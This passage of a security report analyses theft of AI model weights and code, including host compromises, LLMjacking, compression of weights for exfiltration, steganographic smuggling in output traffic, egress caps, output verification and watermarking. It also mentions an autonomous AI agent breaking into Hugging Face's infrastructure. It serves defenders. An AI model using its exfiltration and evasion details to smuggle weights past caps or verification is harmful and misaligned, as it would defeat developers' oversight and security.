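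The intruders may have wanted access to running models rather than their weights. Fireworks connects the attacks with LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Greig reports that Mandiant has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. For these criminals, a stolen access key is more convenient than a weight file because they don't need their own processors. A key also works for closed models, whose weights would be far harder to get.

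### What else a host can reach

Companies that use a host like Fireworks often give it access to their own systems. David describes three customers that traced incidents to Fireworks. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. At Cursor, which makes a programming tool, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from coding agents. An attacker used credentials in some of those records to put a tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. No company has confirmed that the same intruders were behind all three incidents.

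The third customer was Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion customers' workspaces. This may not conflict with Fireworks' finding about prompts and answers, because Notion had also used Fireworks to classify how its customers were using AI, and transcripts stored for that purpose would not have been passing through the service. A host's promise not to keep prompts doesn't cover other data it stores, including checkpoints from training jobs.

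Customers also depend on the host to tell them what they have lost. Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November but did not warn that attackers might have accessed customer data until 6 November, a month after the first intrusion. The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that some of the customers may never have heard of.

According to 杨, Fireworks has since replaced credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. These are sensible measures, but customers can't easily check them. RAND's rule that no third-party service should have access to weights at SL3 or above would prohibit the arrangement. It would also prohibit much of the business of companies like Fireworks, whose customers mostly use them to avoid running their own machines.

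Hugging Face, where Miqu first appeared, also had an intrusion in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Tampering is the main worry for those models, since anyone can already copy them.

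### How much the public record can show

Even after the Fireworks case, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of closed weights from a frontier developer's own systems as of 5 December 2026. None of the largest closed models is known to have leaked through an outside copy either. Their developers mostly sell access through an API, so an ordinary customer has no copy to leak. But a developer that rents its computing relies on another company's staff and machines, as Fireworks did.

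The public knows about the Llama and Miqu leaks because the leakers posted the weights for anyone to download. A state that stole weights would keep them secret, and its intruders might go unnoticed for a long time. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the Russian intruders who tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds had about 14 months of undetected access to other organisations. Someone who broke into an AI developer's systems in October 2025 and stayed hidden as long might only now be discovered.

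Even when a victim finds an intruder, the public may not learn what was taken. Nevo said governments often keep such losses classified and companies try to play them down. Honest early reports can also be wrong; Fireworks' first bulletin was wrong about models. A theft of weights alone might not lead to the kind of notice Uber filed with state attorneys general, because the stolen files would not contain personal details like those of Uber's drivers.

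A rough calculation shows how much depends on the thief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a theft has happened, and that a theft of this kind would stay secret 80% of the time. If nothing has become public, the chance that it happened is still:

**(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%**

If such thefts stayed secret only 20% of the time, the same lack of known thefts would lower the chance to about 5%. The percentages are only illustrative, but the second case is closer to what one would expect of criminals, who usually have to advertise what they want to sell, as TeamPCP did with Mistral's code. The first case is closer to what one would expect of a state. The lack of any known theft is therefore fairly reassuring about criminals but is weak evidence about intelligence services.

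## An experiment in compressing weights for theft

No theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so researchers have to use experiments to learn how one might go. In January 2026, Brown, Rivera, Hendrycks and Mazeika published a study of how far a thief could shrink a weight file before moving it. They compressed small open models, tested what the models could still do, and used a simple formula to estimate what the same compression would mean for a model the size of GPT-4.

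### Why a thief can compress more than a developer

Lossless compression shortens a file so that the recipient can rebuild it exactly. It relies on patterns, and weights have few. A common 16-bit format gives each weight one bit for its sign, eight for its rough magnitude and seven for its finer digits. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026), a technical report from Cloudflare, notes that the eight magnitude bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information and that the others hardly compress. Even a perfect compressor would need about 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits per weight, a saving of about a third. Cloudflare's tool saves less because it compresses only part of the model. Cloudflare's *Unweight*, a blog post on the same work, reports a saving of 15–22%.

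Lossy compression saves far more space because it permanently discards detail. Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 16 is lossy, as are all the methods in the rest of this section. A company that compresses a model for customers needs the result to be fast and accurate as soon as it loads. A thief can accept a damaged copy and train it further to recover some of the lost ability. This training may be slow and expensive, but the thief has to do it only once and can therefore compress the file more heavily to begin with.

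*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, claimed that this would allow up to 16-fold compression with little loss. The 2026 study claimed between 16-fold and 100-fold.

### How compression changes the odds

The study imagines a thief who already controls a server that holds the weights and who hides pieces of them in ordinary traffic to users' accounts. Two formulas give the number of days this takes and the chance of finishing unnoticed:

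**T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)**

**chance of success = (1 − p)^T**

| Symbol | Meaning | The authors' assumption |
|---|---|---|
| T | Days needed to move the whole file | Calculated |
| M | Size of the weights before compression, in bits | 28.8 trillion (1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits) |
| c | Fraction of the file left after compression | 1/32 |
| E | Data the service sends each user per day, in bits | 240,000 for text alone |
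| N | Number of accounts the thief controls | Up to 200,000 |
| s | Share of that traffic that can carry hidden data | Up to 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection on any one day | 0.1% |

The paper's "compression ratio", c, is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a 16-fold reduction means c = 1/16. Many people would take the term to mean how many times smaller the file becomes, but entering 16 would make the calculated theft time 16 times longer than without compression.

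Suppose the defender has a 1% chance of noticing the thief each day, and the uncompressed file would take 100 days to move. The thief's chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Compressing the file 16-fold cuts the time to 6.25 days and raises the chance of success to 0.99^6.25, or about 94%.

The paper's own assumptions give much longer times, because a text service sends each user so little data. The next table applies these assumptions to several degrees of compression, with N and s at their upper limits.

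| Reduction | Bits per parameter | Days needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| 8-fold | 2 | 750 | 47% |
| 14-fold | 1.15 | 430 | 65% |
| 32-fold | 0.5 | 188 | 83% |
| 160-fold | 0.1 | 38 | 96% |

Compressing the weights 8-fold is enough to raise the theft's chance of success from near zero to about even. Greater compression, which is more doubtful, matters mainly for speed, since the transfer would still take two years at 8-fold.

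The results in the table also depend heavily on what the service sends out. If users receive images as well as text, the paper's estimate of E rises to 12.24 million bits, 51 times the text-only figure. The thief could then move the uncompressed file in 118 days with an 89% chance of success, which is better than 32-fold compression achieves with text alone. Compression matters most where outgoing traffic is already small, for example because the developer has capped it.

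### What the compressed models could still do

Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on two open models from the Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compressed each model, trained it further, and then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. They compared the results with those of AQLM, an existing compression method meant for ordinary use.

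| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction | Uncompressed score | Brown and colleagues | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

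The strongest result is the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which lost only 1.6 points, while AQLM's version did no better than guessing. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about a 14-fold reduction, slightly short of the 16-fold reduction in the study's summary. At 0.58 bits, the model lost another 6.5 points. This further loss is relevant to the estimate about GPT-4, because a 32-fold reduction leaves only half a bit per parameter.

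The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse. At about 1.5 bits, it scored 22 points below the original, losing about half of its margin over guessing, though it still beat AQLM by 14.5 points. It also scored below the smaller model at 2.03 bits, even though its file was more than three times as large (1.3 GB against 0.4 GB), so a thief would have done better to download the smaller model for free.

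Part of the difference may come from the training used to repair the models after compression. The researchers trained the smaller model on a billion tokens and the larger one on only 50 million. More training might have brought the larger model closer to its original score, but it would also have taken more compute. If a trillion-parameter model needed as many tokens per parameter as the smaller Qwen2 did, the repair would take about 670 billion tokens. That is only a guess, since nobody has tried it, but it would add a large training run to RAND's short list of what a thief needs besides the weights.

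The exam also understates the damage. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model assigned about a third less probability, on average, to the correct next token of ordinary web text than the original did. At 2.03 bits, the drop was only about 5%. Together, the exam and web text results support an 8-fold reduction in this model's size with very little loss, and a 14-fold reduction with some loss.

### Harder tests than multiple choice

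Several later studies suggest that multiple-choice exams miss much of what compression does to a model. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, compressed a model with 1.7 billion parameters to roughly two bits per weight, then repeated the process, leaving out various steps. The average score on seven standard question-answering tests stayed between 53.7% and 54.8%, but accuracy on mathematics problems that require long chains of reasoning fell from 43% to between 28% and 37%.

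Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, used much longer tasks. A model with 27 billion parameters worked as a programming agent on 113 jobs that take an agent about 50 minutes on average. The original model solved 44. A copy compressed to 2.5 bits per weight solved 46, a difference well within chance, while a 2-bit copy solved 33. Kim also cites someone else's 3-bit version of the same model, which scored within a point of the original on competition mathematics but, in a separate set of tests, solved only 63% as many programming jobs as the original.

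These models show which abilities compression is likely to degrade first, but they were compressed for normal use, so they don't directly show what a patient thief could do. Frontier models are worth stealing partly because they can work independently for long periods, and Brown and colleagues report no test of that ability.

Kim tuned the compressed models by comparing them with the full-precision original, as did Sukthanker and Cameron. A thief who had taken only the compressed copy would no longer have the original. Tuning before the theft would mean using the victim's machines, where somebody might notice.

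### The claim of 100-fold compression

The study's largest figures concern Llama-3-70B, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Brown and colleagues compressed its weights to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, and measured the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. The error was low enough for them to suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. They did not fully evaluate the model, citing limited resources, so there is no evidence that a copy this small would work or that further training could make it work.

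A low reconstruction error isn't enough, because errors in some weights do far more harm than errors in others. Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed the compression method in *ShamAN-Q* to account for this. Their results at very low precision are also discouraging for a thief. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Going from about 1 bit per weight to 0.55 raised perplexity by 54% (from 11.8 to 18.2) for a model with 8 billion parameters, and by 69% (from 23.0 to 38.8) for one with 0.6 billion.

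A more basic reason for doubt is that the compressed copy may be too small to hold the model's knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 2 to 4 bits. At 2 bits, Llama-3-70B could hold up to 140 billion bits of knowledge. A copy compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter has room for 7 billion bits, a twentieth as much.

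This argument would be decisive only if the model were storing as many facts as it could. It may not be. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), summarizing the same research, notes that facts that appear less often in training take up less of a model's capacity. A repair could also train many public facts back into the copy. But a thief who has to restore most of the model's knowledge this way is paying for much of the training that the theft was supposed to avoid.

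A very low number of bits per weight can also understate the size of the whole file, as with the "2-bit" version of Mistral Large 4. *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) aims at 0.1 bits per weight and reduces a model with 13 billion parameters to just under 0.9 GB. The whole model averages roughly half a bit per parameter, so it is about 31 times smaller than the original, not the 160 times that 0.1 bits would imply.

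### How ordinary compression has caught up

Companies have begun to offer models compressed about 16-fold for everyday use, though in 2024 only a thief seemed likely to want so large a reduction. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* describes a model with 8.2 billion parameters that is 14 times smaller than a 16-bit equivalent, the same factor as in the best result from Brown and colleagues. The company calls the model's performance competitive, but it has an interest in saying so. According to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, a larger model in the series keeps most of its ability in mathematics at 1 bit but loses more on agentic tasks, instruction following and images.

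Academic methods have used even fewer bits per weight. *BTC-LLM* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3.1% drop in accuracy on standard tests for a 13-billion-parameter model at 0.8 bits. *NanoQuant* (Chong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to get below 1 bit without retraining the whole model, and Mei and colleagues built on it seven months later.

A defender should therefore assume that any capable thief can use published methods to shrink weights about 8-fold and keep most of their value. A reduction of about 14-fold is plausible, though the model would probably do worse on difficult work. Nobody has published a working large model compressed 100-fold. All the tests of ability described here used models with at most 27 billion parameters, and frontier models may lose more or less ability when compressed.

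### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the daily chance of detection as fixed, however much data the thief moves. But a thief who sends twice as much per day finishes in half the time and is probably easier to spot each day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that compressing a very large file takes computing power on the compromised server, which the defender might notice. If compression alone carried a 20% risk of discovery, the 94% chance in the earlier example would fall to about 75%.

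The calculation also starts with the thief already in control of a server where the weights are readable. Gaining that control is the hardest part of many intrusions, and the formula leaves out its probability. The 94% is therefore the chance of finishing a theft that is already well under way. If only one attempt in a hundred got that far, the overall chance would be less than 1%.

Source code thefts do little to fill in the missing numbers. The intruders at F5 moved far less data than a weight file contains and were apparently inactive for much of their stay, so their case is little help in estimating how long someone could send out stolen data every day without being noticed.

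### Three defences that change the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of altering a model to make theft harder or easier to trace.

One was to train the model so that its weights compress badly. Compression works partly by exploiting similarities between different rows of weights. Fine-tuning a small model with a penalty on such similarities increased the data needed to compress it to the same quality by 3–10%. In the earlier example, an extra 10% would lengthen the theft from 6.25 to 6.9 days and lower its chance of success from 94% to 93%. In *Towards Quantization-Adversarial Reparameterizations*, Ma tries a more drastic approach, rearranging a model's weights so that it works normally at high precision but fails once someone applies a standard compression method, though a thief could use a non-standard one.

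The paper also examines a moving-target defence, in which the developer regularly transforms the weights in a way that changes the individual numbers but not the model's answers. A thief who copies the file piece by piece over several weeks then ends up with pieces that don't fit together. But the thief can convert the pieces back to a common form, and the paper concludes that the defence is insufficient on its own. Adding noise to the weights made the conversion less accurate but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and according to the paper, a sophisticated thief would probably filter the noise out.

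They preferred the third defence, a forensic watermark. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode a hidden message, such as the time and the server where that copy was running. If the weights turn up somewhere, the developer can read the message and work out which machine the copy came from. They computed the mark in a tenth of a second on one processor and recovered the full message without errors after fine-tuning the marked model. At that speed, marking all 6,250 running copies in the earlier example would take about ten minutes of processor time.

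The watermark requires few resources and was the only one of the three that worked in the tests. However, it cannot stop a theft, and the developer needs to obtain the stolen weights to read it. That could happen with a public leak like Miqu's, but not if a state kept the weights to itself.

The tests were also milder than the theft the study describes. The fine-tuning in the tests used 1.2 million tokens, while the researchers used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many, to repair their compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. They report no test of the mark after heavy compression and say they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A developer would want results from both tests before relying on the mark.

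### Why source code needs none of this

A thief who takes source code has little reason to compress it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the common program gzip reduces most text to about a third of its size without loss. For 5 GB of repositories, that would cut the transfer at 1 Gbit/s from 40 seconds to about 13. The saving would often be smaller, since repositories usually store their history already compressed.

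Lossy compression would ruin source code, though a model's weights can tolerate it. A model's answer depends on many weights at once, so small errors in most of them do limited harm, and further training can correct some of the damage. The 50,000-line training pipeline described earlier contains about 2 million characters, so a copy with one character in a thousand wrong would contain 2,000 errors. Some would fall harmlessly in comments, but many would stop the program from running, others would change what it did without warning, and a single error in an access key would make the key useless.

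## Limits on data leaving the servers that hold weights

The weights of a frontier model fill a large file even after heavy compression, so a defender can guard against theft over the network by counting how much data leaves the data centre. If a data centre has sent out only 100 GB since a model arrived there, nobody can have copied a 500 GB file out of it over the network. The defender doesn't have to recognise the thief or understand the traffic. An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave.

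The argument for egress limits is based on arithmetic, the judgement of RAND's experts, one developer's account of its own controls, and laboratory tests on small models. There appears to be no public record of an egress limit stopping a theft of frontier weights.

### How long a cap delays a thief

Suppose the servers that hold the 500 GB file from earlier (one trillion parameters at 4 bits each) are limited to sending out 1 GB per day. A thief would then need at least 500 days to copy the file, by which time the model may have lost much of its value. Disguising the data wouldn't help, because the limit applies to all outgoing data.

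Compression would shrink the file to 250 GB at 2 bits per parameter, a level the experiments in the previous section support, or to 144 GB at 1.15 bits, which would do more damage to the model.

Serving customers is a bigger difficulty, because the cap has to leave room for the model's answers. Ten million users would receive 300 GB per day at the compression study's figure of 30 kilobytes (KB) of text per user per day. The developer can't set the cap lower without turning customers away, and a thief who controls the servers can use the same allowance to send out weights.

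| Daily cap | 500 GB file (4 bits) | 250 GB file (2 bits) | 144 GB file (1.15 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 500 days | 250 days | 144 days |
| 10 GB | 50 days | 25 days | 14 days |
| 300 GB | 40 hours | 20 hours | 12 hours |

These are minimum times. A thief who used the whole 300 GB would leave customers without answers, so an unnoticed theft would have to be slower. Even so, a simple cap works much better for machines that don't serve customers, such as those used for training and research, than for a popular product's inference servers.

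### Anthropic's account of its limits

In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outbound data in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. AI Safety Level 3 is a set of requirements in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stricter protection as models become more dangerous. To meet these requirements, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the computing environments where weights reside. The company considered the bandwidth controls more experimental than most of the others, which followed established practice elsewhere.

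Anthropic gave no figure for the limits. It expected to lower them over time, until even a thief who had compromised much of the company's other systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also reported that setting the limits had already made unusual traffic easier to detect, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as a step in that direction.

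ASL-3 does not aim to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. An egress limit might still hinder them, since it slows any thief who can't change or bypass it.

The 2025 report describes an early version of the controls, so those in use today may be much stricter. A later Anthropic risk report classes weight security as a "blocking intervention", separate from monitoring that reviews activity after the fact. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, AI models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks was the main reason for changes throughout the risk report, including its appendix on weight security.

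### RAND's limit in hardware

RAND proposes limits on outgoing data at several security levels. At SL3, they apply to environments where researchers need to run their own code on the weights. RAND suggests letting such an environment send out less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and gives the example of a server limited to 400 KB an hour.

At SL4, the limit covers every network connection between the protected machines and the outside world. It has to be built into the hardware, for instance by using cables that can carry only a little data, so that an intruder who takes over a server can't remove it by changing software settings. RAND suggests a total of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year, though it says choosing the right figure needs more research. At that rate, a complete copy would take 20 years.

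RAND advises developers to calculate such limits from the 4-bit size of a model, because a thief could discard the rest, and to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller still. Even without that second assumption, the SL4 limit is very tight. Five percent of the 500 GB file is 25 GB per year, or about 68 megabytes (MB) per day. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 200 tokens per second. If each customer's answer arrives at 50 tokens per second, the machines could serve only four customers at a time.

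A developer might try to solve this by dividing its machines into many protected groups, each with its own slow cable, but it would also have to limit the total data leaving all of them. RAND allows several protected setups and appears to apply the limit to each. If each of the 6,250 running copies in the earlier example had its own allowance of 68 MB per day, together they could send out about 430 GB per day. A thief who controlled all of them through a flaw in their shared software could collect a different piece from each and have the whole file in a little over a day.

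Some of RAND's other limits are less strict than they appear. One suggestion for SL3 is to allow each approved researcher 1 GB per month, with at most 50 accounts. The total of 50 GB per month is also the most that RAND would let out of a completely isolated network at SL5. At that rate, a 500 GB file would take ten months to leave, and a 250 GB version would take five. These allowances would be safer for a much larger model. At SL5, the protection comes mainly from a separate rule that several people must review and approve anything that leaves.

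RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about egress limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Part of the disagreement may be about which machines to limit. A cap of a few gigabytes per day could be tolerable for a research cluster but impossible for a service with millions of customers.

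### Checking that answers come from the model

For inference servers, Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume. The check relies on a language model's answers being largely reproducible. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible choice, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Someone who knows the model, the customer's request and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. If a thief has put other information into the answer, it will differ from what the model would have produced.

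The system logs each request, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks some of these at random and repeats the calculation with a trusted copy of the model. Small differences between the two results are normal, because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds them. To measure this variation, the researchers sent the same request with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the resulting texts, there was only one continuation. For a Llama model run on their own machines under controlled conditions, the figure was 99.8%.

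The verification server therefore estimates how likely rounding errors alone were to produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones. It also checks whether the token was among the model's top choices before the random draw. A thief who wants to avoid being flagged can use only the small differences the check tolerates.

The paper assumes an attacker who fully controls the inference server and every answer it sends, and who has an outside partner able to send any request. It also assumes that the attacker cannot steal the hardware, send signals by other means such as the timing of answers, tamper with the verification server or the log, or predict which answers the system will check.

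The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 requests from a collection of real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic without being flagged. This would slow a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model from servers that send out 1,000 GB per day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

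In the example with 10 million users, 0.5% of the traffic is 1.5 GB per day, so stealing the 500 GB file would take 333 days instead of 40 hours, and stealing the 144 GB version would take 96 days. The 0.5% is an upper limit for those requests and settings, and the researchers expect real thieves to extract less. But they leave open whether an attacker could find requests for which the check has to tolerate more variation.

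### False alarms and cost

The paper's summary puts the false-alarm rate below 0.01, which is 1%, but its introduction puts it at 0.01%, a hundred times lower. A large service's 300 GB per day is 75 billion tokens at four bytes per token. If the developer checked 1% of them, it would wrongly flag 7.5 million tokens per day at the 1% rate and 75,000 at the 0.01% rate.

Even the smaller number of flags is too large to investigate one by one. A security team would have to add up the flags for each customer, server or period and look for unusual totals. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of how to add them up to the developer, because it depends on how a thief spreads the theft. Using a single account for months, for example, leaves a different pattern from using thousands of accounts for a day.

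Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once, typically three to ten times faster. The developer also needs to check only a small sample. If a thief has altered 1% of all messages, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered message, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. At an average of 2 KB per message, a day's traffic of 300 GB is 150 million messages, so the larger sample is less than 0.01% of them. Even checking 1% of all messages should add less than 1% to the computing bill, unless the developer chooses slower machines for extra security.

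The harder part is protecting the verification server and the log from an intruder who already controls the inference servers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having separate teams run the verification server on isolated machines. This server also holds a copy of the weights, but the developer can set a very tight egress limit on it because it only has to output a verdict. The check will miss any data the intruder sends without logging it. A developer could look for this by comparing the amount of data in the log with the amount that left the inference servers.

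The method also depends on the inference software. Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely token, which would give a thief more room to smuggle data out. The researchers discuss how to adapt their method to speculative decoding but did not test it. One of them, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic. They thank another colleague for insights from putting the scheme into practice, but all the results they report come from the small open models.

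### Compressing the model's answers

A developer can also set a lower cap if it compresses the answers it sends to customers. Language models compress text well because they predict it well. If two computers run the same small model, one can send the other only the information needed to correct the model's predictions. The developer would run the small model on both sides of the egress limit. The protected servers would send out compressed answers, and a machine on the other side would expand them into the original text for the customer. That machine would not need a copy of the valuable weights.

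In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, the April 2026 paper cited in the previous section, Rinberg and colleagues compressed answers from Claude models to about 7% of their original size without losing anything. When they first asked the model to restate its answer concisely, the compressed result was between 3% and 4% of the original size. In the example, these methods would cut daily traffic from 300 GB to about 22 GB or 10 GB. With the cap lowered to match, stealing the 500 GB file would take at least 23 or 49 days.

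A third method reduces the data sent much further but is less convincing. A small model (Claude Haiku) answers a question, then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own answer, and a large model (Claude Opus) replies. Only the ten replies have to leave the servers, because the large model can work out what the small one will ask. The replies total 10 bits, which is between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer from Opus. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, Haiku got between 7% and 72% right after the exchange, depending on the test.

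Much of that gain came from letting Haiku try again. The researchers repeated the procedure with Haiku answering its own questions, without any information from Opus. On a set of school mathematics problems, it then solved 19% of the ones it had missed, compared with 23% when Opus answered. On harder competition problems, it did slightly better alone (11% against 7%). Ten bits from the large model seem to help on some tasks, but they can't replace its full answers.

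Lossless compression looks like the most practical of the three, since customers get exactly the text the large model wrote. It requires extra computing for every answer because a small model has to run on both sides. A developer could combine it with output checking, but the benefits may overlap because both rely on the model's text being predictable.

### What a cap does not stop

All these calculations assume that the service sends only text. If it also sent images, traffic for 10 million users would rise to about 15 TB per day, based on the compression study's 51-fold increase, and the 500 GB file would equal 47 minutes of traffic. A developer could put image generation on separate servers, but only if a separate model produces the images.

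Developers also have good reasons to move whole copies of the weights, such as saving checkpoints during training, keeping backups and sending finished models to new data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post critical of the company, infers from the wide availability of Claude that Anthropic sends its weights to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Anthropic's 2025 report says that such partners must have equivalent security controls, including approval for each model deployment.

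Each of these transfers needs an exception to the egress limit, and a thief may try to use the exception instead of breaking the limit. RAND's approval rule for full copies guards against this. Anthropic requires a second person's approval before an employee gets access to weights, and the permission expires automatically. In 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in general.

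Backups can weaken an egress limit even if they are encrypted. Rinberg and colleagues point out in their paper on output checking that an intruder who copies an encrypted backup from somewhere else needs only the key from the protected servers. A common type of key is 32 bytes long, which is too small for any practical egress limit to stop. The developer has to protect the backups and the keys separately.

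An egress limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. At SL4, RAND recommends guarding the machines, banning other devices near them, and removing or blocking unused ports. At SL5, people may take data out of an isolated network only on devices that can hold less than a hundredth of the full weights.

Smaller models are harder to protect with a cap on outgoing data. At 10 GB per day, a thief could copy a 35 GB model like Miqu in three and a half days, compared with 50 days for the trillion-parameter model. RAND warns that limiting the rate may stop being a workable defence if much smaller models become dangerous. A developer that keeps models of several sizes on the same machines would have to base the cap on the smallest one worth protecting.

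### Why the same cap does little for code

With a cap of 1 GB per day, stealing a 500 GB weight file would take 500 days, but copying 5 GB of repositories would take only five. The most valuable code may be much smaller. The 50,000-line training pipeline from the earlier example is 2 MB, which would take five hours to copy at RAND's 400 KB an hour. A researcher with an allowance of 1 GB per month could send it out 500 times.

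To make the theft of those 2 MB take 500 days, a company would have to cap outgoing data at 4 KB per day, or about 100 lines of code. Engineers routinely move more code than that, so they could not work under such a limit. Most of this traffic also never passes through the servers that hold the weights, so a cap on those servers would not affect it.

Output checking can't protect source code either. A verification server can recalculate what a model should have answered, but a company has no way to calculate which files an engineer should have opened that day. It can look for unusual behaviour, such as someone downloading hundreds of repositories they have never used, but a thief who wants only one repository may look like any other engineer.

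## What a partial theft is worth

A thief who needs weeks to get a weight file past an egress limit may lose access before copying all of it. Code theft can also be partial, as when intruders took part of F5's code. In either case, the damage depends on what the thief has and what they would have to rebuild.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a stolen fragment of a frontier model, so the evidence here comes from how models work, RAND's expert judgement and some informal arguments. The evidence on distillation is mostly accusations by American companies and agencies, which the Chinese government rejects.

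### Part of a codebase

The most valuable idea in a codebase may take up only a few lines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how important an insight is and how easy it is to defend. One of their examples is the attention mechanism. It lets a model work out which other words matter for the one it is processing, and the central calculation fits on one line:

**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V**

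The attention step in a transformer model can be written in one line of code that computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q, K and V are grids of numbers that the model computes from the text, d is the length of each row of K, and softmax turns a row of scores into proportions that add up to 1. "Attention Is All You Need", a paper by Google researchers, made this formula public in June 2017. A few months earlier, a competent engineer who had copied only the file containing that line could have written much of the rest of the model's code.

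To use an important line of code, a thief would first have to recognise it as important. A research repository contains many experiments, and the code alone rarely shows which ones worked. A short table of results might therefore be worth more than the code it describes. The price of a whole collection, such as the $25,000 that TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code, doesn't show how much any one file is worth.

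Someone who wants to copy an entire product has less use for part of the code, because a program with missing pieces usually won't run. Part of the code can still be enough to find flaws in a product that other people use.

### Part of a weight file

A language model uses a grid of weights to turn each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through its layers in order. Each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a final grid turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. A thief needs the first grid to put text into the model and the final one to get text out.

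A missing layer in the middle often does less damage than one might expect, because most layers only slightly change the list of numbers they receive. Researchers who shorten open models to make them cheaper to run can often remove several of the later layers with a modest loss in performance, especially if they train the model a little afterwards. But they can test the whole model to choose which layers to remove, while a thief who loses access halfway has only whichever pieces were copied first.

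What those pieces contain depends on how the developer divides the model among its processors. In the earlier example of a 2 TB model on 16 processors, each processor holds 125 GB. If the developer splits an 80-layer model by layer, each processor holds five complete layers. If it instead splits every layer 16 ways, a thief who copies one processor's memory gets a sixteenth of each layer and no complete layer.

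A model built from experts uses only a few of them for each token, but stealing it without even a small share of its experts can affect almost every token. Suppose the model has 60 layers with 128 experts each and uses 4 per layer, or 240 for every token. If a thief is missing a tenth of the experts and the model uses all of them equally often, an average of 24 of the 240 will be missing. The chance that a token avoids all the missing experts is 0.9^240, or about one in 100 billion. The thief could make the model choose among the remaining experts, but the calculation would still be damaged for almost every token.

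Calculations about weight theft usually treat an incomplete copy as worthless. The formula in the compression study counts the days until the whole file has moved, and RAND's suggestion of letting out perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year makes sense only if 5% is worth little. The assumption is too strict for a nearly complete copy, which further training might repair, but this hardly changes the defender's position. With a cap of 1 GB per day, a thief who can manage with 90% of the 500 GB file needs 450 days instead of 500. The assumption fails badly only when most of the value is in a small file.

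### Small files that hold much of the value

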